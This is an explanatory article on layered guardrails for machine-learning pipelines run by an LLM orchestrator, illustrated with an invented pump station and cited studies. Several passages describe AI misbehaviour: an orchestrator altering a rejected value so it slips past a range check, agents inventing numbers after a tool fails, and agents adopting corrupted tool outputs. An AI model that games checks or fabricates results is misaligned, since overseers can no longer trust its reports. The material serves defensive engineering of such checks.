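# Layered validation guardrails for machine-learning pipelines run by a language model

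## How a language model runs a machine-learning pipeline, and where checks can sit

A machine-learning pipeline is a chain of programs that collects data, feeds it to a trained predictive model and passes the prediction to the person or program that will use it. In most pipelines, ordinary code sets the order of these steps. Some developers now let a large language model (LLM) set it instead. An LLM is a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text, which can include instructions for other programs. The LLM receives the data, picks a predictive model, reads the result and acts on it.

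Bad data, a poor prediction or a bad choice by the LLM can lead to a harmful action, so engineers add guardrails to such a pipeline. A *guardrail* is a check outside the LLM that can pass, block, change or escalate an input, a prediction or an action. A layered design combines several guardrails. It validates inputs, tests whether separate predictions agree, and applies business rules on what the LLM may do and how often.

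### From data to action

The LLM that runs the pipeline is its *orchestrator*. It decides which model or tool to call, with which arguments, and what to do with the result. It works through *tool calls*, which are structured requests to run a program, query a predictive model or carry out an action. The LLM only writes the request, and ordinary software executes it. A guardrail in that software can test the request before it runs.

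One round goes like this:

1. Data arrive from sensors or a database, and the software adds them to the orchestrator's context, the text from which the LLM works.
2. The orchestrator picks a predictive model.
3. It fills in the arguments, such as which machine, which period and how far ahead.
4. The software runs the model and adds the prediction to the context.
5. The orchestrator reads the prediction and chooses an action, or chooses to do nothing.
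6. It issues a tool call for that action, and the software carries it out.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* that each tool's output stays in the context and influences later choices. A mistake in step 1 can therefore still affect step 6. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, distinguish retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something in the outside world. A query to a predictive model changes nothing outside, so the system can discard a bad answer, but it cannot always undo a shutdown. Kim and colleagues also note that conventional software mostly follows a sequence its developers wrote beforehand, whereas an LLM can assemble the sequence as it runs. Because nobody can list every possible sequence in advance, the checks have to sit at points that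 every sequence must pass through.

TimeCopilot (Garza and Rosillo, 2025), an open-source forecasting program, works this way up to step 5. Its LLM takes over the routine of a human forecaster. The program first computes features of the data, such as trend and seasonality. The LLM then proposes candidate models, starting with simple statistical ones, and the program compares them by cross-validation, hiding part of the past data, having each model forecast it and measuring the error. The LLM proposes more complex models only when the simple ones fall short. It then picks the best-performing model, produces the forecast and explains it in plain language.

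A sample run in the TimeCopilot documentation uses a well-known series of monthly airline passengers. Of five models, AutoARIMA had the lowest cross-validation error, 1.82 against 3.12 for the runner-up, and its forecast for January 1961 was 476.33. In another example, a user asks how many passengers to expect over the next twelve months, and the program answers "approximately 5,919". The underlying forecast may be good, but the series counts passengers in thousands, so the answer taken literally is too low by a factor of a thousand.

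*TemporalBench* (2026) lists TimeCopilot beside several similar systems, including TimeSeriesScientist and TS-Agent. TimeCopilot takes no action in the outside world, but industrial maintenance systems come closer to the full loop. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides a simulated environment built around data-centre cooling equipment, in which one LLM agent coordinates four others that handle sensor data, failure modes, forecasts and work orders. *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance* (Di Maggio, 2025) is a review that outlines the same path from signal to diagnosis to work order. Di Maggio finds near-term value in agents that inform and support decisions, and calls for stronger governance and safety evidence before they get more autonomy.

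### An invented pump station

An invented pump station illustrates where a pipeline can go wrong. One sensor on the pump reports vibration once a minute (valid range 0 to 50 mm/s), and another reports bearing temperature (valid range −20 to 150 °C). Two predictive models, A and B, each estimate the chance that the pump will fail within 24 hours. The orchestrator may slow the pump, shut it down, restart it or order an inspection, and a second pump is on standby.

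A wrong input can lead to a bad decision even when every later step is reasonable. Suppose a technician fits a new vibration sensor that transmits micrometres per second, so a harmless 4.2 mm/s arrives as 4,200. Both models return a chance of failure near 1, and the orchestrator shuts down a healthy pump. Input validation can catch this error before any model runs. Its simplest form is the *range check*, which tests whether a value lies between fixed lower and upper limits, and 4,200 lies far outside them. Other unusable inputs look ordinary. In one scenario by Patel and colleagues, a user wants a forecast of a chiller's energy use, but the power reading was 0.0 for days because the chiller was off. A range check would accept zero, which is a legitimate value for power, but the right response is to decline to forecast.

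**A wrong prediction.** The sensors now correctly report 6 mm/s and 70 °C, and the bearing is sound. Model A returns 0.85 because its training data came from a smaller pump, for which 6 mm/s indicated a fault. Model B returns 0.10. An orchestrator that queries only model A shuts the pump down. *Prediction agreement* is a test that two or more predictions for the same case differ by no more than a set amount. With a limit of 0.20, for example, these two predictions fail because they differ by 0.75. TimeCopilot can instead merge several models' forecasts into a median, which reduces the effect of outliers, but the median alone doesn't show how far apart the forecasts were.

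**A wrong action on a right prediction.** Both models correctly return 0.30. The orchestrator shuts the pump down, although an inspection would have been enough. The standby pump is in the workshop, so the station stops delivering water. The pump's controller accepts the request because it names a real pump and a real command. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) treats this kind of failure as silent because the tool carries out the request and returns no error. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail for LLMs that use tools, counts invalid calls separately from calls that lack authority or approval. A *business rule* is a condition that the operator sets and that an action must meet before the system carries it out, such as "no shutdown without a working standby pump".

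Commands that each follow sensibly from the latest prediction can still do damage when they are repeated too often. Suppose the estimate fluctuates between 0.48 and 0.52, and every minute the orchestrator shuts the pump down if the estimate is above 0.50 or restarts it if the estimate is below. Ten starts in twenty minutes can burn out a large motor. A *cooldown* sets a minimum time before an action may be repeated or reversed. *Hysteresis* uses different thresholds for stopping and starting, such as a shutdown above 0.60 and a restart only below 0.40, so that small fluctuations do not switch the pump on and off. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also lists repeated calls among the typical failures of LLM agents, though the calls it describes were inappropriate from the start.

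### Layers outside the orchestrator

*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues against relying only on the orchestrator's instructions to enforce these rules. An LLM samples each decision, so it follows a written rule only with some probability, and past a certain number of rules, each new one competes with the others for the model's attention. Hong and colleagues found violations in 20 to 78 percent of benchmark tasks when the rules were only in the prompt.

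In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) rank constraints by what it takes to break them. A prompt-only constraint fails whenever the LLM errs or someone inserts a contrary instruction into its input. A code-checked constraint fails only through a bug in the check. A capability-bound constraint cannot fail, because the system lacks the means to violate it. For instance, an orchestrator with no restart tool cannot restart anything. Code-checked constraints also depend on accurate input. A rule about the standby pump, for example, needs an accurate signal of whether that pump works.

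The general idea of layering is older than LLM orchestrators and does not depend on them. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, an entry in a collection of engineering practices for machine learning, describes guardrails as mechanisms separate from the model that limit what the system may do, whatever the model predicts. It sorts them into four groups:

- Input guardrails test the type, structure and range of incoming data and reject or flag what looks wrong.
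- Output guardrails test the format and range of predictions, apply policy rules, and send doubtful cases to a fallback or a person.
- Operational guardrails cap the number of retries, set timeouts and stop calling a model whose error rate has passed a threshold.
- Governance guardrails come from design work: the team lists every constraint, turns each into an explicit test and investigates every violation in production as an incident.

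At the pump station, the range check is an input guardrail, and prediction agreement and the business rules are output guardrails. A cooldown is most like an operational guardrail, but it limits actions in the world rather than calls to a model. SE-ML sets a design aim of several independent checks that must all fail before harm gets through, but it reports no measurement of how well this works. Independence is also hard to achieve. For example, models A and B both depend on the same vibration sensor.

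When a check runs matters as much as what type of check it is. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, distinguishes checks before execution, monitoring during it, and inspection of the results afterwards for audit and recovery. A check made afterwards can confirm that the pump stopped, but it can't restore the water the town has already gone without. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, likewise separates guardrails on inputs, on final outputs and on tools. According to OpenAI's related documentation, output guardrails run only for the last agent in a workflow, whereas tool guardrails run every time the tool they protect is called. If a team put its shutdown rule in an output guardrail, the rule would therefore be applied to the orchestrator's closing message, after the pump was already off.

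### Verdicts, failures and errors

In the system built by Naik and colleagues, a guardrail intercepts every proposed tool call and either passes it, blocks it, or returns corrective feedback. Corrective feedback also blocks the call, but it gives a reason, such as a missing required parameter, and the LLM may revise the call and try again. If the LLM runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history. Handing the decision to a person is called *escalation*. A system can also escalate before any check has failed, by pausing before each sensitive action to wait for approval.

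A guardrail can also change a request. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) describes an LLM that distributes network traffic over servers. In 120 steps it proposed a larger shift than the rules allowed, and the guardrail reduced the shift to the limit. At the pump station, a guardrail might change a request to slow the pump to 10 percent of its speed to 40 percent. The software then has to report the change to the orchestrator, which will otherwise plan its next step around the wrong speed.

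When a check cannot give a verdict, it *fails open* if it lets the item through and *fails closed* if it stops the item. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which screens what programmers send to coding assistants, fails closed after a ten-second timeout, an unparseable answer, a network or service error, or an unrecognised verdict. The justification is that a leak of confidential data is irreversible, while a needless block only annoys a programmer. *LEANGUARD* also fails closed on calls whose effect it cannot determine, such as a market order without a price.

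That reasoning only partly applies to a pump. If the check on shutdowns fails closed while the bearing is seizing, it blocks the shutdown and the pump runs until it is wrecked. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots under LLM control, fails closed for ordinary actions but lets the operator authorise a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or calling for human help. It also warns against failing open by accident, where the LLM's raw command is executed because the checking program has crashed. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a milder option for a conversational assistant. After an invalid tool call or inconsistent data, the system falls back to a cautious answer based on the information it already has, and the fallback cannot invent actions.

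Even a working check makes two kinds of error. A *miss* is a bad input, prediction or action that the check lets through. A *false block* is a sound one that it stops. Narrower limits usually reduce misses but increase false blocks. If a check stops 0.5 percent of sound requests in a station where the orchestrator makes one request a minute, it causes about seven false blocks a day. Whether a block counts as false depends on what the operator wanted. In harmless test episodes, *LEANGUARD* stopped 15,291 calls, of which 61.7 percent lacked authority or approval. Such blocks are expected in a read-only set-up, where the LLM may look but not alter anything.

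### Rules in code and judgments by models

A *rule-based check* is a guardrail written in ordinary program code. A *model-based check* uses the verdict of a trained model, often another LLM. Hong and colleagues call these symbolic and neural checks, and emphasize that an engineer can prove what a symbolic check will stop, whereas a neural check only makes a bad action less likely. *Reason Less, Verify More* makes a similar distinction: a rule in code always gives the same verdict for the same request and state, while an LLM judge is another call to a model whose answers vary.

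Code needs a definite condition to test, though, such as whether the standby pump is running. A technician's note that the bearing "sounded a bit rough on Tuesday" is too vague for that, so a model-based check may be the only automatic way to consider it when deciding on a restart.

### What different evidence can show

A derivation shows, without an experiment, what a check must do if its assumptions hold. If every vibration reading goes through the range check and the code is correct, a reading of 4,200 cannot reach the models. The same reasoning shows that the check will accept a reading of 4.2 from a loose sensor even when the pump is shaking at 20.

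A benchmark shows how a check performed on selected tasks, with particular LLMs and often with simulated tools. The choice of tasks can matter a good deal. Naik and colleagues, for example, removed scenarios with several equally valid solutions because these produced inconsistent scores, but such cases are common in real maintenance. End-to-end benchmarks are also limited because, as Weng and colleagues point out, they show that an agent failed a task but not which check was missing.

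Reports from working systems seldom show what would have happened without the guardrails, and a statement that guardrails exist is weak evidence of protection. Weng and colleagues examined 496 places in 40 open-source systems where a program calls an LLM and acts on the reply. At 82 percent of these places the program made checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3 percent met every requirement that their task implied. LLM agents drew up those requirements without access to the code, and human reviewers checked them. One of the systems, Codewhale, checked whether the LLM's reply contained code before running it as a program, but did not check whether anyone had approved running it.

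No published experiment appears to have tested input validation, prediction agreement and business rules together on the same pipeline. Any claim about how they work in combination has to be inferred from evidence about the individual checks.

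## Range checks and other input validation: what they can and cannot rule out

The weakest input checks test only the form of a value. Stronger ones compare it with physical limits, earlier values, other values in the same record, or the model's training data. Every check relies on an assumption about what the data should look like, so a wrong value that fits the assumption will pass.

### Types, schemas and units

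A *type check* tests whether a value is the right kind, such as a number rather than a word. A *schema* extends this to a whole record by listing the fields, their types, how often each may be missing and which values each may take. At the pump station, a schema check stops a record that lacks a vibration reading or gives the temperature as "n/a".

Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) described Google's well-known system of this kind in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, which later authors usually cite as Breck et al. According to Colyer's *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, the software derives a first schema from existing data, which engineers then correct and keep under version control. The system checked several petabytes of data a day for more than 700 pipelines. Google released it as an open-source library, which Caveness, Zinkevich and colleagues (2020)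 presented in *TensorFlow Data Validation*.

Later work tries to reduce the manual labour. *Auto-Validate* (2021) infers validation rules from data, because engineers who write them one column at a time cannot keep up with large pipelines. *Data Quality Awareness* (2024), a survey, describes schemas that adapt automatically when the data change. In Google's library, by contrast, a person decides after each violation whether to fix the data or update the schema, as *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains. Without that safeguard, a schema could adapt to a faulty sensor and let its bad readings pass.

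Well-formed data can still be wrong. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a validation system at Meta. The paper calls schema checks necessary but not sufficient, because most pipelines have them and still suffer from corrupted data.

A type check, for example, cannot detect a wrong unit, because 140 is a valid number in any unit. Suppose a technician replaces the pump's bearing sensor with one that transmits degrees Fahrenheit, while the software still expects Celsius. The bearing is at a normal 70 °C, which the new sensor reports as 158. The range check rejects this reading because the valid range ends at 150 °C. The next morning the bearing is at 60 °C and the sensor reports 140, which passes the check. The models then receive a temperature 80 degrees too high, and the orchestrator may shut down a healthy pump.

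The range check accepts any number from −20 to 150. If the readings are in Fahrenheit, that range covers true temperatures from about −29 to 66 °C. A bearing that normally runs at 60 °C would read 140 and pass, so the error could last for months. Sending the unit with every value is safer, because code can then compare it with the expected unit and convert if necessary. This still fails if the unit label is wrong, for instance because the technician changed the sensor but not its configuration file.

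### Physical and statistical limits

Physical limits come from what the sensor can measure or what the machine can do. A sound reading almost never violates them, so they cause few false blocks. Narrower limits would catch more unit errors. With an upper limit of 100 °C, the check would stop every Fahrenheit reading from a bearing hotter than about 38 °C. But it would also stop a true reading of 105 °C from a bearing that is about to fail, and the station needs that reading. The limits for valid data must therefore be wider than the limits for healthy operation.

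Statistical limits come from past data. For each *feature* (one input to the predictive model), an engineer might accept the central 99 percent of past values. A single limit of this kind stops 1 percent of sound values, but the cost grows quickly with the number of features. If a record has 20 independent features, the chance that a sound record passes every check is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.818,$$

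so about 18 percent of sound records fail at least one. At one record a minute, this makes about 260 false blocks a day, before any other layer adds its own. The figure is lower if the features rise and fall together, because they then tend to fail on the same records. To bring the total back to 1 percent, each limit would have to admit the central 99.95 percent of values. If the values follow a normal distribution, the limits then move from about 2.6 to 3.5 standard deviations from the mean, and any error that falls between the two now passes.

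Meta's pipelines have tens of thousands of features. Shankar and colleagues report that engineers used to receive an alert whenever the share of non-missing values in a feature fell by more than 30 percent. The engineers got so many false alarms that they silenced the alerts and eventually abandoned the method. The replacement, GATE, groups features that vary together and averages their deviations, so a single odd feature is less likely to trigger an alert.

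Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each with about a month of data and at least 20,000 features. When thresholds were set to catch 90 percent of real failures, the share of GATE's alerts that were correct was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method. The ratio was 2.9 on the dataset with fewer failures and 1.3 on the other. These results do not transfer directly to the pump station, because GATE checks a whole day of data before a model is retrained, whereas the station must check each reading. Averaging is also a poor idea when there are only two sensors and the main concern is that one is broken. Shankar and colleagues suggest that a simpler check on missing values might be preferable for pipelines with few features.

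### Changes over time

Fixed limits go out of date as machines age and seasons change. Shankar and colleagues give a rolling alternative, which accepts a daily statistic $Q(t)$, such as the average temperature, if

$$|Q(t) - \bar{Q}| \le z\sigma.$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the statistic over the previous seven days, and $z$ is a threshold, for example 3.

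Rolling limits can miss a slow drift. Suppose the sensor's error grows by the same amount $d$ every day and nothing else changes. The previous seven daily averages then lie between $d$ and $7d$ below today's, with a mean $4d$ below it and a standard deviation of $2d$. Today's value is always two standard deviations from that mean, however fast the sensor drifts, and a threshold of 3 never triggers an alert. A fixed limit will at least stop the readings once they leave the valid range, so both are worth keeping.

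A *rate-of-change check* compares each reading with an earlier one. A large bearing heats slowly, so a limit of 5 °C per minute would catch the jump from 60 to 140 when the Fahrenheit sensor starts up. But a minute later the reading moves from 140 to 141, which would pass. The check therefore has to compare new readings with the last accepted one, or keep the alarm on until someone clears it. Vibration is harder to check this way because a cracked bearing can make it jump within seconds, and a tight limit would reject the readings that show the fault.

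A *freshness check* tests how old a reading is. If a gateway loses contact with its sensor and keeps sending the last value, 60 °C, that value passes the type, range and rate checks indefinitely. Comparing its timestamp with the current time reveals the problem, but only if the timestamp records when the value was measured rather than when the gateway sent it.

Missing values are easy to detect when the field is empty, but some programs put a number there instead. Colyer retells the story of a Google outage in which a data service began to fail on some requests and returned −1 as an error code. Because −1 was also a valid value for the feature, the data looked normal. The error codes went into the training data, and the next model learned to predict −1. At the pump station, −1 would also look like a valid bearing temperature on a cold day.

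Google's validator can detect this by comparing two batches of data. It finds the value whose frequency has changed the most and raises an alert if the change exceeds a set amount. Colyer notes that product teams had struggled to interpret standard statistical distances and to set thresholds for them. The simpler measure also identifies the value responsible, which would have been −1 in the outage.

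### Relations between fields and distance from the training data

Some errors show up only when code compares two fields. In the scenario by Patel and colleagues, a power reading of zero is normal because the chiller is switched off, but the same reading from a running chiller would indicate a fault. A rule that checks power against the on/off state can tell the two cases apart. Writing such rules requires knowledge of the machine, and the rules fail if both fields come from the same faulty source.

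The *Mahalanobis distance* covers many relations at once. It measures how far a record lies from the centre of the training data, taking into account how the features vary together:

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

Here, $x$ is the record as a list of numbers, $\mu$ is the list of feature means in the training data, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair varies together.

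Suppose temperature and vibration have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. A record that is two standard deviations above the mean in both has a squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ of about 4.4. A record with temperature two standard deviations above its mean and vibration two below has a $D^2$ of 40. For two normally distributed features, 99 percent of records have $D^2$ below about 9.2. The second record, from a hot bearing with little vibration, therefore fails a check set at that limit, although each of its values lies within its own 99 percent limits.

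The formula works best when the training data form a single cluster. If they come from a pump that ran either at full speed or at idle, the mean lies between the two, so a speed at which the pump never ran gets a small distance. Measuring the distance to the nearest past records avoids this problem. *Data Quality Awareness* also lists trained anomaly detectors, such as isolation forests and autoencoders.

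An unusual record may be correct, and a pump close to failure usually produces unusual records. A small distance also does not mean that the prediction will be right. Model A's training data came from a smaller pump and included readings of 6 mm/s, so the distance could be ordinary even in the case that the model predicted incorrectly. The check would need pump size as a feature to detect the difference.

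### Reject, clamp, fill in or flag

The software still has to handle a value that fails a check. The table shows four ways to handle the Fahrenheit reading of 158 when the bearing is actually at 70 °C and the last valid reading was 60 °C.

| Response | What the models receive | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | No temperature | No prediction until a valid reading arrives |
| Clamp to the limit | 150 °C | A wrong value now counts as valid |
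| Fill in the last valid reading | 60 °C | An old value hides a real change |
| Flag | 158 °C with a warning | The model or orchestrator ignores the warning |

Clamping only reduces the error here from 88 degrees to 80, and the wrong value now passes every later range check. The result is worse for the vibration sensor that transmitted micrometres, because clamping turns its harmless reading of 4,200 into 50, the most alarming value the models can receive.

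Clamping can also hide a drifting sensor. Suppose a sensor reads a little higher each week and eventually passes 150 °C. If the check rejects these readings, the number of rejections climbs until someone investigates. If it clamps them, the models receive a steady 150, and a log that stores only clamped values no longer shows that the sensor is still drifting. Clamping is reasonable for a small excess with a known cause, such as a flow meter that reads −0.1 when nothing flows, as long as the software keeps the raw value and counts the corrections. (Limiting the size of an action is a separate matter, since that limit reflects what the operator permits.)

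Substituting a value for a missing or rejected reading keeps the models running through a short gap. Substitutes need a time limit and a marker that distinguishes them from measurements, or a pump that fails during a sensor outage will still look healthy. Flagging loses no information, but most predictive models have no input for a warning, so someone has to decide what the warning changes. For the pump station, a sensible policy would be to reject impossible values, fill gaps of a few minutes, and flag statistical outliers for a person to review.

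### Errors that the orchestrator adds

The LLM can still alter data that have passed every check. If the orchestrator writes the arguments of a tool call itself, it may copy 60 °C as 66 °C, and a range check accepts both.

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues measured a related problem in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026). They gave LLM agents a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions, most of which asked for a number from its output. The simulator printed each result in its report, such as a pH of 2.751, and the agents could have it write the result to another file with more digits, such as 2.75065. When the report was delivered as a file, three GPT models left it unopened in 42 to 60 percent of runs and often answered from the longer number. They also tended to cut off digits instead of rounding, which gave 2.750 and a wrong answer. In the cases where this mattered, GPT-5.2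 chose the truncated value 26 times out of 35, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once out of 35.

Telling agents that the report was the authoritative source helped, while telling them to round correctly did not. With the first instruction, agents that saw the correct value gave the correct answer about 99 percent of the time. The questions were unusually sensitive to shortened numbers because the answer options often differed only in the last digit. Shortening a number can still matter in practice when the number is close to a threshold. If a rule permits a shutdown above 0.60 and the orchestrator shortens a failure estimate of 0.609 to 0.6, the estimate no longer meets the rule. In contrast, a temperature error of a thousandth of a degree makes no difference to a pump.

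Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested what happens after a wrong argument gets through. In runs with simulated tools, Gurram changed one argument of the agent's first tool call to a value that was wrong but valid under the schema, such as another city, another patient or a date 180 days away. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4 to 74.5 percent. The rise was 44.7 percentage points where the altered call ran without an error. The agents were mostly older models, and their instructions omitted the parameter schemas, which helps explain the high error rate even without the change. When a panel of LLM judges assessed the answers using only descriptions of the tasks, the measured rise was 2.5 points. The judges had no access to the correct tool output, so they could not tell whether a plausible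 answer was correct.

An LLM orchestrator might also change a number to satisfy a check. If the guardrail rejects a temperature of 158 with a message that the maximum is 150, the LLM can resend the call with 150 or 15.8, and either value will pass. A range check does not protect against this, and Zhang and Gurram did not measure how often it happens.

One remedy is to compare each argument with its source record before the call runs. If the orchestrator requests a prediction with a temperature of 66 °C, code looks up the latest reading for that pump and finds 60 °C. Another is to pass a reference instead of the number. The orchestrator then requests a prediction for "pump 1, last 60 minutes", and ordinary software fetches the readings. This prevents the orchestrator from miscopying or adjusting a measurement, but it can still specify the wrong pump or period. Gurram's substitutions were often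 of this kind, so the references need checks too, for example against the pump named in the original request.

Arguments can change after the LLM has written them. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines how the programs that relay a call can alter it when they convert it from one format to another. Its tool, INTACT, rejects calls that it cannot deliver as written. Comparing arguments with their source is therefore most useful just before execution.

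### Source matching and the "zero hallucination" claim

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of source matching for documents, aimed at hallucinations, or outputs that the source does not support. The system, HALO, scores each value that an LLM extracts from a document between 0 and 1. In a worked example, an exact match in the text contributes 0.30, a match beside the right label (such as "Total Due") 0.40, a valid format 0.15 and a plausible range 0.15. The correct total, €1,234.56, scores 1.00. If the LLM swaps two digits and returns €1,243.56, the value still passes the format and range checks, but its score drops to about 0.30. A separate check also catches the error, because the items on the invoice do not add up to the extracted total.

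The word "zero" in the paper's title claims more than the paper measured. Răduță and colleagues explain that it describes the system, which should let no hallucination reach a user unnoticed, rather than the model, and they concede that some will still get through. Their case study, in which the hallucination rate falls from 0.28 to 0.08, is hypothetical. They tested a simplified version of the matching check, built separately from their company's product, on 2,700 LLM responses in which human annotators had marked unsupported statements.

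The check caught 84 percent of the responses with hallucinations, but only 41.5 percent of the responses it stopped contained one. About 65 percent of all responses were sound, so these figures imply that the check stopped roughly 64 percent of the sound ones. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that a check ranks a random bad response as riskier than a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5, source matching scored 0.64, and two LLM judges each scored about 0.84. Averaging the matching score with a judge's did no better than the judge alone.

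Much of that weakness comes from free text, where a faithful summary may share few exact words with its source. On text generated from structured records, the check caught 95 percent of bad responses, and 65 percent of its alarms were correct. Comparing one numerical argument with one known record is easier, and correct code will find every mismatch, but it must use the right record. If it searches the whole context for the number 60, it may find the temperature of a different pump. A match also shows only that the orchestrator copied the value faithfully, so the Fahrenheit reading of 140 would pass because it matches its source.

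### A semantic check on a whole pipeline

Valid, correctly copied data can still be processed in a way that doesn't suit them. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills*, built a system called EvoML to catch such errors while LLM agents construct a machine-learning pipeline. The agents work in four phases, from preparing the data to exporting the finished pipeline, and the orchestrator applies three kinds of check after each phase. Ordinary code runs the structural checks, which test whether the expected files exist in the right format, and the execution checks, which test whether the programs finished properly. For the semantic check, an LLM uses written domain knowledge to judge whether the result suits the task.

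In one example, an agent prepared a set of CT scans by rescaling their intensities with a method meant for MRI. CT intensities have a fixed physical meaning, so the agent should have clipped them to a suitable range instead. The structural and execution checks passed because the files had the expected structure and the program ran without error. The semantic check caught the mistake, and the system sent the phase back for a retry before training began.

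Zhao and colleagues compared EvoML with and without its checks on eight medical-imaging datasets, with three runs per dataset. Removing the checks lowered the final model's quality score from 0.92 to 0.74 on FLARE22, a task of outlining organs in CT scans, and from 0.95 to 0.71 on FastMRI, a task of reconstructing MRI images. The automation score, which drops when people have to step in, fell from 1.0 to 0.53 on the dataset with the largest drop. Results on the easiest task, classifying organs, hardly changed.

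These effects are large, but the comparison removed all three kinds of check at once, along with the automatic retries they trigger, so it does not show how much the semantic check contributed. The design can stop only the errors that its checks detect, although Zhao and colleagues claim that it structurally prevents errors from spreading. The semantic check is an LLM's judgment, and the experiments did not measure how often it misses a mistake or rejects a sound result.

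## Agreement between predictions: when it signals reliability and when it does not

A predictive model can receive correct readings and still return a wrong answer, as model A did for the pump with 6 mm/s of vibration. A system can sometimes detect this by comparing the answer with a second one. Agreement is good evidence only if the two answers are rarely wrong together, and in most experiments they are wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent.

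### Four comparisons under one name

Engineers use "agreement" or "consistency" for four different tests. (Using a forecast to test a proposed action is a separate technique.)

| What the test compares | Fault it can catch | Fault it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Two models on the same case | An error that only one model makes | An error that both make |
| One model at successive moments | A jump due to a bad reading or an unstable model | A steady error |
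| Repeated runs of the orchestrator | A choice that varies by chance | A mistake that recurs in every run |
| The orchestrator's stated result and the number the model returned | A miscopied or invented number | A wrong number, copied correctly |

If model A's estimate jumps from 0.30 to 0.90 and falls back a minute later, the cause is more likely a bad reading than a bearing that failed and then recovered. But a real failure can also begin with a jump, so a new estimate flagged by this test should be checked rather than discarded.

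The software logs the number the predictive model returns, and code checks that the orchestrator reports exactly that number. This check needs no threshold because the two numbers should be identical. If the model returned 0.30 and the orchestrator writes 0.33, the check fails, even though two models whose predictions differed by 0.03 would count as agreeing. If people want rounded figures, code should do the rounding.

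In the chemistry experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents whose report went to a file computed the correct value about as often as agents that received the report directly, but they gave that value as their answer less often. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed stated a value anyway, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response marked the call as failed. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) proposes that every reported number must trace back to a verified tool output, and that otherwise the system reports the failure instead of a number.

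A number that can be traced to a tool's output can still be wrong, because the output itself may be wrong. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 LLMs corrupted results from web search, a second LLM and a program that runs code. On average, the LLMs adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68 percent of those from web search. Comparing an LLM's number with the tool's output would not catch these errors, since the two would match.

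### From a difference to a verdict

For two numerical predictions $a$ and $b$, the check takes four steps:

1. Obtain $a$ and $b$ for the same machine, moment, unit and forecast period.
2. If either is missing, return "no verdict".
3. Compute the difference $d = |a - b|$.
4. Accept if $d$ is at most the tolerance $\tau$, and otherwise report a disagreement.

Two predictions can agree within the tolerance and still lead to different actions. Estimates of 0.45 and 0.55 are within a tolerance of 0.20, but if the orchestrator shuts the pump down above 0.50, only the second triggers a shutdown. Code can therefore also test whether both predictions lead to the same action.

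An *ensemble* is a set of models whose predictions the system combines. As *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) explains, the members often share one design and differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they see the training data. The system uses their mean $\bar{y}$ as its prediction and measures their spread, for example by the standard deviation of the $M$ members' predictions $y_i$:

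$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

If the spread $s$ is above a threshold, the system *abstains*, or returns no prediction. Five estimates of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.85 have a spread of 0.33, so the system would abstain if the threshold were 0.10.

The tolerance should come from held-out data, that is, past cases with known outcomes that neither model saw in training. For each candidate tolerance, an engineer counts how many cases the check would have accepted and how many of those were wrong. At the pump station, a case might count as wrong if the mean of the two estimates lies on the wrong side of 0.50. Invented results for 1,000 cases could look like this:

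| Tolerance | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Observed error | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 700 | 7 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 0.20 | 850 | 17 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| 0.30 | 930 | 37 | 4.0% | 5.2% |

An engineer who will accept at most 2 percent errors might choose a tolerance of 0.20. But the true error rate at that tolerance could be as high as 3 percent, the upper limit, so only 0.10 meets the target with some confidence. Trying several tolerances on the same data also favours whichever did well by chance, and a final test on fresh cases corrects for that. The cases also need to be reasonably separate, because a thousand consecutive minutes from one healthy pump contain far less information than a thousand readings from different weeks.

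### Why fewer alarms can mean less protection

Suppose models A and B now only answer yes or no to the question of whether the pump will fail, and each is wrong in a share $p$ of cases. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. Then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p),$$

$$P(\text{disagree}) = 2(1-\rho)\,p(1-p).$$

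With only two possible answers, two wrong models necessarily give the same wrong answer, so the check accepts every joint error. For models that are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the formulas give:

| Error correlation | Cases with disagreement | Cases with both wrong | Share of accepted cases that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 14.4% | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
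| 1 | 0% | 10% | 10% |

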